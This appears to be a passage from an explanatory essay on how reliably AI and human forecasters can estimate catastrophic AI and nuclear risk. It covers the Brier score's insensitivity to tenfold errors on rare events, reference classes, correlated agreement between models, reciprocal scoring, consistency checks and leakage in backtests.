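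The models had three more months of news than the experts, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two days before they made these forecasts, so their higher forecast may simply reflect faster expected progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports the experts' forecasts for different speeds of progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. AIRO's 6% is not conditional on any speed of progress, yet it is higher than the experts' figure for rapid progress. The models probably also assigned more risk to advanced AI than the experts did.

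AIRO also covers the speed of AI progress. The models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. These are conditional forecasts, so they don't show how much a policy of slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

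The models' estimates also varied widely around the 6% median. Opus 5 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, below the experts' median, while GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%, nearly four times the experts' median. A leader who consulted only one of them could come away less worried than the experts or much more worried, depending on the model.

### Estimates that count different events

Some published risk figures are much higher because they cover smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. AIRO's threshold for a global catastrophe is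 about 830 times as many deaths, and it excludes financial losses.

The LEAP panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Someone quoting "the experts' estimate of a major AI disaster" could therefore accurately report either 62% or 2%.

### Whose accuracy the institute appeals to

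The institute cites the July 2026 parity finding as a reason to take AIRO's numbers seriously, but says only that parity offers "some basis for believing" that AI forecasting may now be state of the art. It also warns that AIRO's forecasts differ from those on its benchmark. The project page calls automated forecasting a promising supplement to asking people.

The systems named in the July finding came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO's first four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute chose AIRO's models for their general ability, not their forecasting scores. That choice is reasonable because strong general ability usually goes with better forecasting, but the parity result was obtained with other systems.

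A bigger difficulty is that none of the scored questions concerned anything like the death of a tenth of humanity. Good Judgment complains that the benchmark omits the "emerging risks, or sparse-data problems" that its clients ask about, and AIRO's questions involve both.

AIRO and the superforecasters have similar accuracy on the benchmark, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 differ widely. AIRO's estimate is 12.3%, close to the AI specialists' median in the 2022 tournament (12%) and nearly six times the superforecasters' (2.13%). The superforecasters might give a higher number today, after four years of fast AI progress, but a good score on short-range questions is compatible with either estimate.

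### A tenfold error that barely affects the score

If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's expected Brier score.

That penalty is tiny compared with the differences between forecasters on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists two published comparisons. In one, a machine scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952. In the other, a machine scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. The smaller gap is 22 times the penalty for the tenfold error. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) calculates that GPT-4.1 has scored about 0.015 better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ForecastBench. That gap is 185 times the penalty.

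Yet a 1% chance of catastrophe carries ten times the expected harm of a 0.1% chance. If the catastrophe would kill 830 million people, the expected deaths are 8.3 million at 1% and 830,000 at 0.1%.

The score is even less sensitive to underestimates of risk. A forecaster who says 0.01% when the truth is 0.1% has also made a tenfold error, but the expected penalty is (0.0001 − 0.001)², or 0.00000081, a hundredth of the penalty for saying 1%. Training a machine to minimise its Brier score would therefore do little to make it distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in ten thousand.

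Scoring these forecasts separately from ordinary ones would help only if there were enough of them. If 300 independent questions each concern an event with a true chance of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens. A forecaster who said 1% each time would have implied only a 5% chance of that, so 300 questions would often be enough to expose the error. Insurers can find that many separate risks of fire or shipwreck, but nobody can do the same for global catastrophes. At one independent question a year, collecting 300 would take three centuries.

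### What 81 years without nuclear war can settle

Nuclear war is a possible catastrophe with a fairly long record, because many governments have had nuclear weapons for decades and none has used one in war since 1945. Small yearly risks of nuclear war add up, just as a treaty's yearly risk of collapse does. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares them to a frequent flyer's risk of a long delay. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 63.4% chance over a century, and a 0.1% yearly chance becomes a 9.5% chance.

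The absence of nuclear war since 1945 only weakly favours a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1%. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is 92% at the lower rate (0.999⁸¹) and 44% at the higher (0.99⁸¹), a ratio of about two to one. A reader who began with equal trust in the two rates should now be 68% confident in the lower one and put the chance of a nuclear war in the next century at 27%. Most of that 27% comes from the one-third chance that the higher rate is right. The odds in favour of the lower rate would reach 20 to one only after about 330 years without a nuclear war.

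These calculations assume that every year is equally dangerous, which historians of the Cuban missile crisis would dispute. If a century's risk is concentrated in a few crises, there have been far fewer than 81 useful observations.

Even two to one may overstate the evidence, because only survivors can count the peaceful years. If half of all nuclear wars left no survivors, the odds would fall to about 1.6 to one. Among possible histories with survivors, 61% would have had no war at a yearly risk of 1%, and 96% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. Half is a deliberately high figure, since most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors. Philosophers also disagree about whether to make this correction. For human extinction, the correction means that our survival so far provides no evidence about the risk, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk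 was.

### Why published estimates of nuclear war differ

In the study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least ten million people by 2045. Harvard Kennedy School's summary presents such forecasts as an addition to formal models, scenarios, war games and surveys, which also have limits. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), Metaculus' professional forecasters estimated the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year. Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year* reports an estimate that Gross calls crude.

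| Who | Event | Stated chance | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts (median) | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters (median) | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| Metaculus professionals | Full-scale nuclear war begins in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% a year | 2% |

The highest yearly rate is 40 times the lowest. Part of the difference arises because the estimates cover different events. A war that kills 100,000 people might count for Gross but would not count in the study. The dates also matter, since the Metaculus forecasters were writing in the year Russia invaded Ukraine, although they judged the risk to be no higher than in a typical Cold War year.

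Gross spoke of an expected timeframe of roughly 35 years. If the chance of war is 2% a year, there is about a 50% chance of one within 35 years, but the average wait is 50 years.

The experts and superforecasters in the study answered the same question, but their estimates differed fivefold. Those who gave high estimates pointed to geopolitical tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and weaknesses in the technology, while those who gave low ones pointed to the continuing success of deterrence. The Metaculus forecasters thought a nuclear exchange was most likely to start through an accident or a false alarm. Whether someone expects the long peace to continue depends on whether they attribute it to deterrence or to luck with false alarms. The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, because it favours the superforecasters' yearly rate over the experts' by only 1.2 to one.

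### Choosing the past cases

Forecasters usually take their base rate from a reference class, or set of similar past cases. *Forecasting AI overview* introduces a series of essays, one of which uses historical catastrophes and extinctions as a reference class for AI catastrophes.

Every event belongs to many reference classes. AI is a new technology, and very few new technologies have killed large numbers of people. It is also a potential weapon. Some people compare it to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species.

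Even a forecaster who counts only AI catastrophes, of which there have been none, must choose when to start counting. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n years as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule avoids giving a probability of zero to things that have never happened. The table applies it to three starting points.

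| Start of the count | Years without an AI catastrophe | Estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% |
| The first electronic computers | About 80 | 1.2% |
| The first *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 | 0.0003% |

The highest estimate is about 50,000 times the lowest, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing between the rows. To choose, a forecaster has to decide which years were real opportunities for an AI catastrophe. That decision requires a view about what kind of AI could cause one, which is most of what the leader wanted to learn from the forecast.

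The choice is narrower for nuclear war, since no country could have started one before 1945. For arms-control treaties, forecasters can at least count past treaties. AI catastrophe is the hardest of the three cases.

### When the models agree

The leader might be reassured if many language models gave similar answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came from a survey of AI researchers and set no deadline.

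The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers.

Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have worked out their answers separately, which would make their agreement less impressive. The models had no web access, yet 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. The models had probably learned much the same published opinions, and their developers had then trained them in similar ways. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus on AI risk that people do not share.

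How much this matters depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If the average correlation is 0.8, AIRO's four models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters and Kauk's 241 models to 1.25, using the formula for an effective number of observations. Adding more models would not raise the total above 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, because measuring errors requires outcomes.

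AIRO's models have more opportunity to do original work than Kauk's because they carry out research before answering. But research can also make their answers more alike if they find the same articles. They may even read the institute's own expert surveys, in which case agreement between the models and the experts would be weak evidence that either is right.

Kauk found two differences between models that simply repeating published opinion would not explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer hardly changed their best estimate but raised the upper end of their plausible range.

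More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, or their estimates may reflect more of what worried people write. AIRO's estimates could therefore rise as stronger models are added, even if the danger hasn't changed. Newer models' estimates in Kauk's data also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5 for older models. A leader could easily mistake the narrower range for a sign that the danger is better understood.

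### The size of the loss

The probability of crossing a threshold leaves out how far beyond it the losses might go. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, made this argument with Tetlock in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguished yes/no predictions, which pay a fixed amount, from real-life exposures, where the loss depends on the size of the event. Forecasting tournaments test yes/no predictions. Taleb and Tetlock argued that rare extreme events have little effect on scores for these predictions but can dominate real losses, and that people often mistake skill at yes/no prediction for protection against those losses.

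AIRO defines catastrophe by a yes/no threshold. Two worlds could each have a 1% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. In the first, such an event always kills 10%, so the expected loss is 8.3 million lives. In the second, half of such events kill 10% and half kill everyone, so the expected loss is about 46 million lives. A forecast of 1% is perfect in both worlds and gets the same expected Brier score, although the expected loss is more than five times as great in the second. A leader might give the difference even more weight, because extinction also rules out recovery.

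The institute can partly meet this objection by asking the machine for the probability of many different death tolls, such as 100,000, one million and ten million. These estimates would describe most of the exposure, but they would be least reliable for the largest tolls, where there are no outcomes to learn from and where most of the expected deaths may lie.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

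In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify such a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from known orbits and physical laws, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third way is to rely on forecasters' personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can measure forecasters' skill on such questions, and that a good record on ordinary events would not reveal a habit of overestimating rare ones. They also argued that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

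The arithmetic of the Brier score supports their point about track records. But it applies equally to forecasters who underestimate rare events, so it isn't evidence that the true risk is lower than AIRO's figure.

Those who want to use the probability estimates reply that a government must decide anyway. Refusing to sign a treaty is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough, or if the treaty is ineffective enough or has serious enough drawbacks. A leader who declines to state a probability still acts as if it were below some level, but leaves that assumption unstated, so nobody can question it.

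Leaders already act on rough odds of disaster. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon apparently led the Biden administration to start a diplomatic campaign in 2022. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later acknowledged that such concerns were part of the reason the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons, and spoke of the possibility going "from 5 to 15 per cent". Such examples show that officials find numerical estimates useful, but can't establish whether those estimates were accurate.

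The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. However, calculating an expected loss requires both the cost of a specified disaster and its probability, and the probability is harder to estimate.

A rough number is good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision. Suppose the treaty would cost $5 trillion in delayed benefits from AI and would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. At the $2.2 million per death implied by AIRO's threshold for smaller harms, 830 million deaths come to about $1,800 trillion. The treaty is worth its cost if

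½ × probability × $1,800 trillion > $5 trillion

which is true for any probability above about 0.55%. The experts' 2% and AIRO's 6% both pass, so the leader would not need to decide which is better. But estimates of 0.1% and 1% fall on opposite sides of the line, and a Brier score can hardly distinguish a forecaster who says one from a forecaster who says the other. The assumption that the treaty would halve the risk is a causal forecast, which no benchmark has tested.

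The economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a public agency build several forecasting models with read-only access to the leading AI companies' code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the estimates passed a set level, the companies would have to pause development until the estimates had fallen for a fixed period. Each disaster would be defined as precisely as an event in a betting contract, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people within a year of a model's release.

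Abaluck wants the agency to validate the machine forecasters before relying on them, using events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as security incidents and the test results of unreleased models. That would identify a forecaster that can't predict developments in AI at all. It would help much less in determining whether a forecast of 0.1% should be 1%, since a forecaster can be well calibrated on frequent events and still be wrong by a factor of ten on the rarest.

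The proposal leaves most of the thresholds open, although Abaluck thinks a more than 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly justify immediate action. AIRO's estimate for an AI catastrophe within 12 months, which is a less extreme event than extinction, was a thousand times lower than that. Regulators would not need precise forecasts if they waited for 10%, but if they set the trigger at 0.1%, they would have to rely on AI forecasters in the range where track records provide the least evidence of accuracy.

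## Grading forecasts when no outcome is available

Nobody can score a twenty-year treaty forecast, or an estimate like AIRO's for 2050, in time to help the leader decide. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcomes. The most developed is reciprocal scoring, which pays skilled forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that have no contact. Everyone forecasts the same question, such as whether a treaty signed this year will still be in force in 2046. The organisers compare each person's forecast with the other team's median and pay more for a smaller squared difference. They can do this within days because the score doesn't depend on what happens in 2046.

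Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may choose whichever answer is easiest to agree on. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody gains by changing alone.

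Now suppose that one of the three, Anna, always does the serious modelling, and the other two know somebody in the group does. They can win only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million becomes the only equilibrium. This is why the method uses people with strong records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

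A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster two reasons to care about the answer. With f for the forecast, θ for the truth and m for the average of the other forecasts, the forecaster tries to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

where α is how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. (The full model also includes the cost of doing research, which a bigger prize makes more worthwhile.) The best forecast is a weighted average:

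f = (α × estimate of θ + π × estimate of m) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also their best estimate of what the others will say, so answering honestly is the best strategy however large the prize.

### What can break it

Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team and by using more than two teams.

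Forecasters can also coordinate without communicating if some answer stands out. Two teams estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe might both settle on the median from the latest expert survey, since each would expect the other to have seen it. Organisers can ask for written reasoning to discourage this, but forecasters can still write reasons for a number they copied.

The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything useful. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who use the same search engine and read the same languages don't search independently, so the real chance could be much higher.

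The most serious problem is an error that everyone shares. Suppose the treaty has a 40% chance of lasting, but both teams believe 67%. All the forecasters say 67% and collect the full prize, and the scores don't reveal the mistake. By the formula, a forecaster who knows the true figure but cares only about the money should still say 67%, while one who cares equally about the truth and the prize should say 53.5%. The game theory explains why people would report what they believe, but it assumes that their beliefs have no common bias.

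### The 2021 experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as accurately when scored on closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts as when scored on outcomes. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the outcomes, and another for the same prizes based on closeness to the panel. In a third group, a lottery decided who won.

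The table gives each group's median error, scaled so that the lottery group's average is zero. Lower numbers are better. The last column covers the whole range of values people thought possible, not just their central estimates.

| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
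| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on central estimates (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03), and both did better than the lottery. The two scored groups also spent similar time and consulted similar numbers of sources, so predicting a panel's forecasts seems to motivate people about as well as predicting events.

However, the questions resolved within four weeks, and participants received a link to past data for each. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on outcomes, which tied their forecasts to reality and gave the people predicting those forecasts a reliable target. On a question about 2046, neither team would have a target tied to outcomes in this way.

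The second experiment used questions that no outcome could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also made causal forecasts of how many would die if the government immediately imposed any one of 11 policies, or either of two combinations of them, all else equal. The table gives some of the medians for both teams together.

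| Policy | Forecast deaths in 2020 | Forecast reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No sudden change | 285,000 | – |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 0 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 273,000 | 7,500 |
| Closing schools | 266,800 | 15,000 |
| Federal mask mandate | 255,000 | 20,750 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 27,500 |
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order | 236,188 | 48,000 |

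The paper's main text gives the first figure as 280,000. The last column is evidently the median of the reductions that individuals expected, so it doesn't equal the difference between the medians in the middle column. For the vaccine prize, one method gives 15,000 lives saved and the other gives zero.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable answers. But both teams drew on the published epidemiological models and the news, which could have led them to agree whether or not their rankings were right.

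The forecasts of total deaths show that the method does little to protect against an error both teams share. The toll for 2020 was just under 379,000, about a third higher than the median forecast. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and forecasters put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths at 5%, but the toll had reached about 317,000 by 29 September. Under the payment rule, a forecaster whose low estimate matched the other team's low median still earned a good bonus.

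The forecasters could have ranked the policies correctly even though their totals were wrong. Later studies found that contact tracing and limits on large gatherings did relatively little, as the forecasters had expected. The forecasters had considered stay-at-home orders the most effective single policy, but several of those studies found only weak evidence that the orders worked. The comparison is rough, because governments often adopted looser policies than the ones in the experiment.

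Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven respondents said they had thought their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

Reciprocal scoring appeals to the leader mainly because it can reward careful answers to the causal question of what signing the treaty would do. This helps support the premise that the probability answers what the leader needs to know. But reciprocal scoring can't show that the forecasters' skill extends to a new kind of question, because using their median as the target already assumes that it does.

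### Predicting other people's fears

The 2022 existential-risk tournament tested whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts, called intersubjective accuracy, might be an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with more of this skill gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause.

The institute's pattern does not show that the lower estimates are more likely to be correct, because it could appear even if the true risk were 20%. People often assume that others think as they do, and estimates can be far above a low median but only slightly below it. Suppose the median participant puts a risk at 1%. Someone who believes 0.1% and expects everyone to agree is wrong about the median by 0.9 percentage points, while someone who believes 20% and expects the same is wrong by 19. This explanation fits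 another finding from the tournament, that the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommended pairing every slow question with a reciprocal one, a practice they called shadowing. Forecasters get quick feedback on the reciprocal question, and researchers can eventually check whether those who did well on it also did well on the slow one. The report advised treating intersubjective scores with caution until they proved useful, for example by predicting real events. The tournament's 2030 questions should provide a fairly large test.

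### Copies of one language model

Reciprocal scoring would be easy to run with AI models, since an organiser could split a thousand copies of one model into two separate groups. The copies would probably get excellent scores, because each could predict the other group's median by answering the question itself. The scores would therefore measure how repeatable the model's answers are. Keeping the groups apart wouldn't help, because copies with the same training can arrive at the same answer without communicating.

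Copies of a model can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that another model had found difficult. On 125 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the same side of 50%, and on 89 of those 125 they were on the wrong side. Some of the forecasts on those 89 questions may still have been good, since an event correctly given a 20% chance happens one time in five. But a leader who took eight matching answers as confirmation would have been misled on many of these questions.

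Copies of a model can also share a bias when they grade outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes three agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro, that looked up the answers to 1,499 questions. Two agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. The three agents' combined decisions would not have annulled any question, but a human who checked 100 of the questions found three that needed annulling.

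Using different models helps somewhat. Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four agents running on models from several developers and got a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent. But reciprocal scoring between different models could still reward a mistake they all learned from similar training data.

### Early-warning indicators

Another approach is to score forecasts of events that should come before the long-run outcome. Karger and colleagues' 2022 report recommends groups of indicators that correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. In 2015, for example, experts nominated three early signs of a future in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040.

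For the treaty, an indicator might be whether either power refuses an inspection in the first three years. Suppose the chance of collapse within twenty years is 33%, and that such a refusal occurs in 60% of treaties that will collapse and 20% of those that will last. The chance of a refusal is then about 33%. A refusal would raise the chance of collapse to about 60%, and three years without one would lower it to about 20%.

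The overall forecast combines these figures:

P(collapse) = P(refusal) × P(collapse | refusal) + P(no refusal) × P(collapse | no refusal)

After three years, the leader can score the machine's forecast of a refusal. The two conditional probabilities of collapse, which link the indicator to the outcome, remain unscored. If refusals were equally common in treaties that last and treaties that fail, a refusal would leave the chance of collapse at 33%, and even a perfect forecast of refusals would not help predict whether the treaty will last.

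Past arms-control agreements could provide some evidence of the link between early signs and later outcomes, but there have been no AI catastrophes to show which signs come first. In the project that followed the 2022 tournament, even the best short-range questions were expected to settle very little.

Indicators are more useful if the leader can keep changing course. Karger and colleagues expect the most valuable forecasters of extreme risks to be people who revise their short-range forecasts quickly, because quick revisions let governments make small corrections. A treaty reviewed every three years would depend less on a twenty-year forecast than a treaty the parties could not amend. That advantage disappears if the treaty fails suddenly or irreversibly.

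A good record on such indicators would support the premise that the machine's forecasting skill is general, because the questions would be about AI and treaties instead of share prices and sports. It would not test whether short-range success on those subjects carries over to forecasts twenty years ahead.

### Contradictory probabilities

Even without outcomes, anyone can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add to 100%. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both.

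Suppose a machine gives a 50% chance that two powers will sign a treaty, a 60% chance that it will last twenty years if they sign, and a 20% chance that they will sign and it will last. The first two answers imply 30% for the third. Paleka and colleagues measure such a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. In a simplified version, the machine buys and sells contracts that pay $1, at prices equal to its probabilities. The trader's gains and losses in cents are as follows.

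| Trade | No signing | Signed, lasts | Signed, collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "signed and lasts" at 20 cents | −20 | +80 | −20 |
| Sell "lasts, if signed" at 60 cents (refund if unsigned) | 0 | −40 | +60 |
| Sell 0.6 of a contract on "signed" at 50 cents | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The trader gains ten cents whatever happens, the gap between 30% and 20%. The leader can learn before the negotiations start that at least one of the three probabilities must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

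To find out whether consistency correlates with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions that had since resolved. The table gives the correlation between the size of a forecaster's contradictions and its Brier score. A high positive number means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news |
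|---|---|---|
| A and B, using a conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check's high correlation, 0.92, is probably due partly to luck, because the check was among the best of ten that the researchers tried on two question sets with two measures of inconsistency. The correlation also arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than this exam, which involves no forecasting.

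Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites. In another experiment, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove one type of contradiction. The adjusted answers did better on the check for that type, but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy. If developers trained a model to pass these checks, passing them might therefore no longer be evidence of accuracy.

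In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles and rewarded it for accurate, well-calibrated answers. Encouragingly, its forecasts on long-term questions also became much more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

That result somewhat supports the premise that forecasting skill is general, since training on resolved questions improved something measurable on distant ones. Even if the machine passed every check, its accuracy might not carry over to the treaty. If it changed its third answer to 30%, its answers would be consistent whether the true chance that a signed treaty lasts is 60% or 10%. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, which will let researchers test whether consistency predicts accuracy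 about four years ahead.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about past events that happened after its training data ends. In principle, these backtests score real forecasts immediately, but information about the outcomes can reach the model in several ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes these.

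A backtest's choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only as "no". A model given the test's date could infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

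Writing questions from later news stories creates another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so a forecaster could guess from the question alone that the answer was yes.

Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was an old article about the Electoral College, which the search engine probably ranked highly because of the later attack.

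The stated end of a model's training data is also unreliable. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and at first said it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place of the meeting. This might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include.

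Paleka and colleagues don't claim to prove that these flaws inflated published scores, and later tests have addressed many of them. Liptay and colleagues gave models a fixed collection of about 15 million web documents, saved when they wrote their 1,417 questions in October 2025. But a collection like this is useful only for a short time. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of events after the questions were written.

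Backtests also let experts study a machine's reasoning on events whose outcomes they know. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24. Opus 4.6 often misjudged leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they had announced. For example, it gave about a 72% chance of a long strike by Nigerian university lecturers because their union's president had promised one. The union suspended its initial two-week strike, kept negotiating and signed an agreement in December. A machine that mistakes a bargaining position for a commitment could make the same error about a government that threatens to leave a treaty.

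A clean backtest is evidence that a good score reflects skill rather than copying, especially if the model can't see market prices. It does little to address the leader's concern about how far ahead the forecasts must look. The questions tested here resolved within three months, and an ordinary backtest of a current model can cover only the short period since its training data ended.

### Models trained only on old texts

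A model trained only on text from before 1931 could in principle make forecasts for 1950 that researchers could score today. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the best-known attempt, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on pre-1931 English books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

They have not yet published any scored forecasts from the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The wording became less probable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off. This measure is only loosely related to forecasting because it can't separate new vocabulary from an unexpected event. A sentence about a satellite, for example, may be improbable under the model because the vocabulary is new.

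The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, in conversation, the model's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Without probabilities on a fixed list of questions, we can't tell whether the model did worse than a sensible person of 1930 would have, although its answers seem to be an extreme case of expecting little change.

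Leakage is also a problem here, because old books are reprinted with modern introductions and archives misdate documents. An earlier version of the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his New Deal laws. The current version contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which would invalidate any question about how the international order of 1930 would end. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train it in conversation, which may have introduced more modern information.

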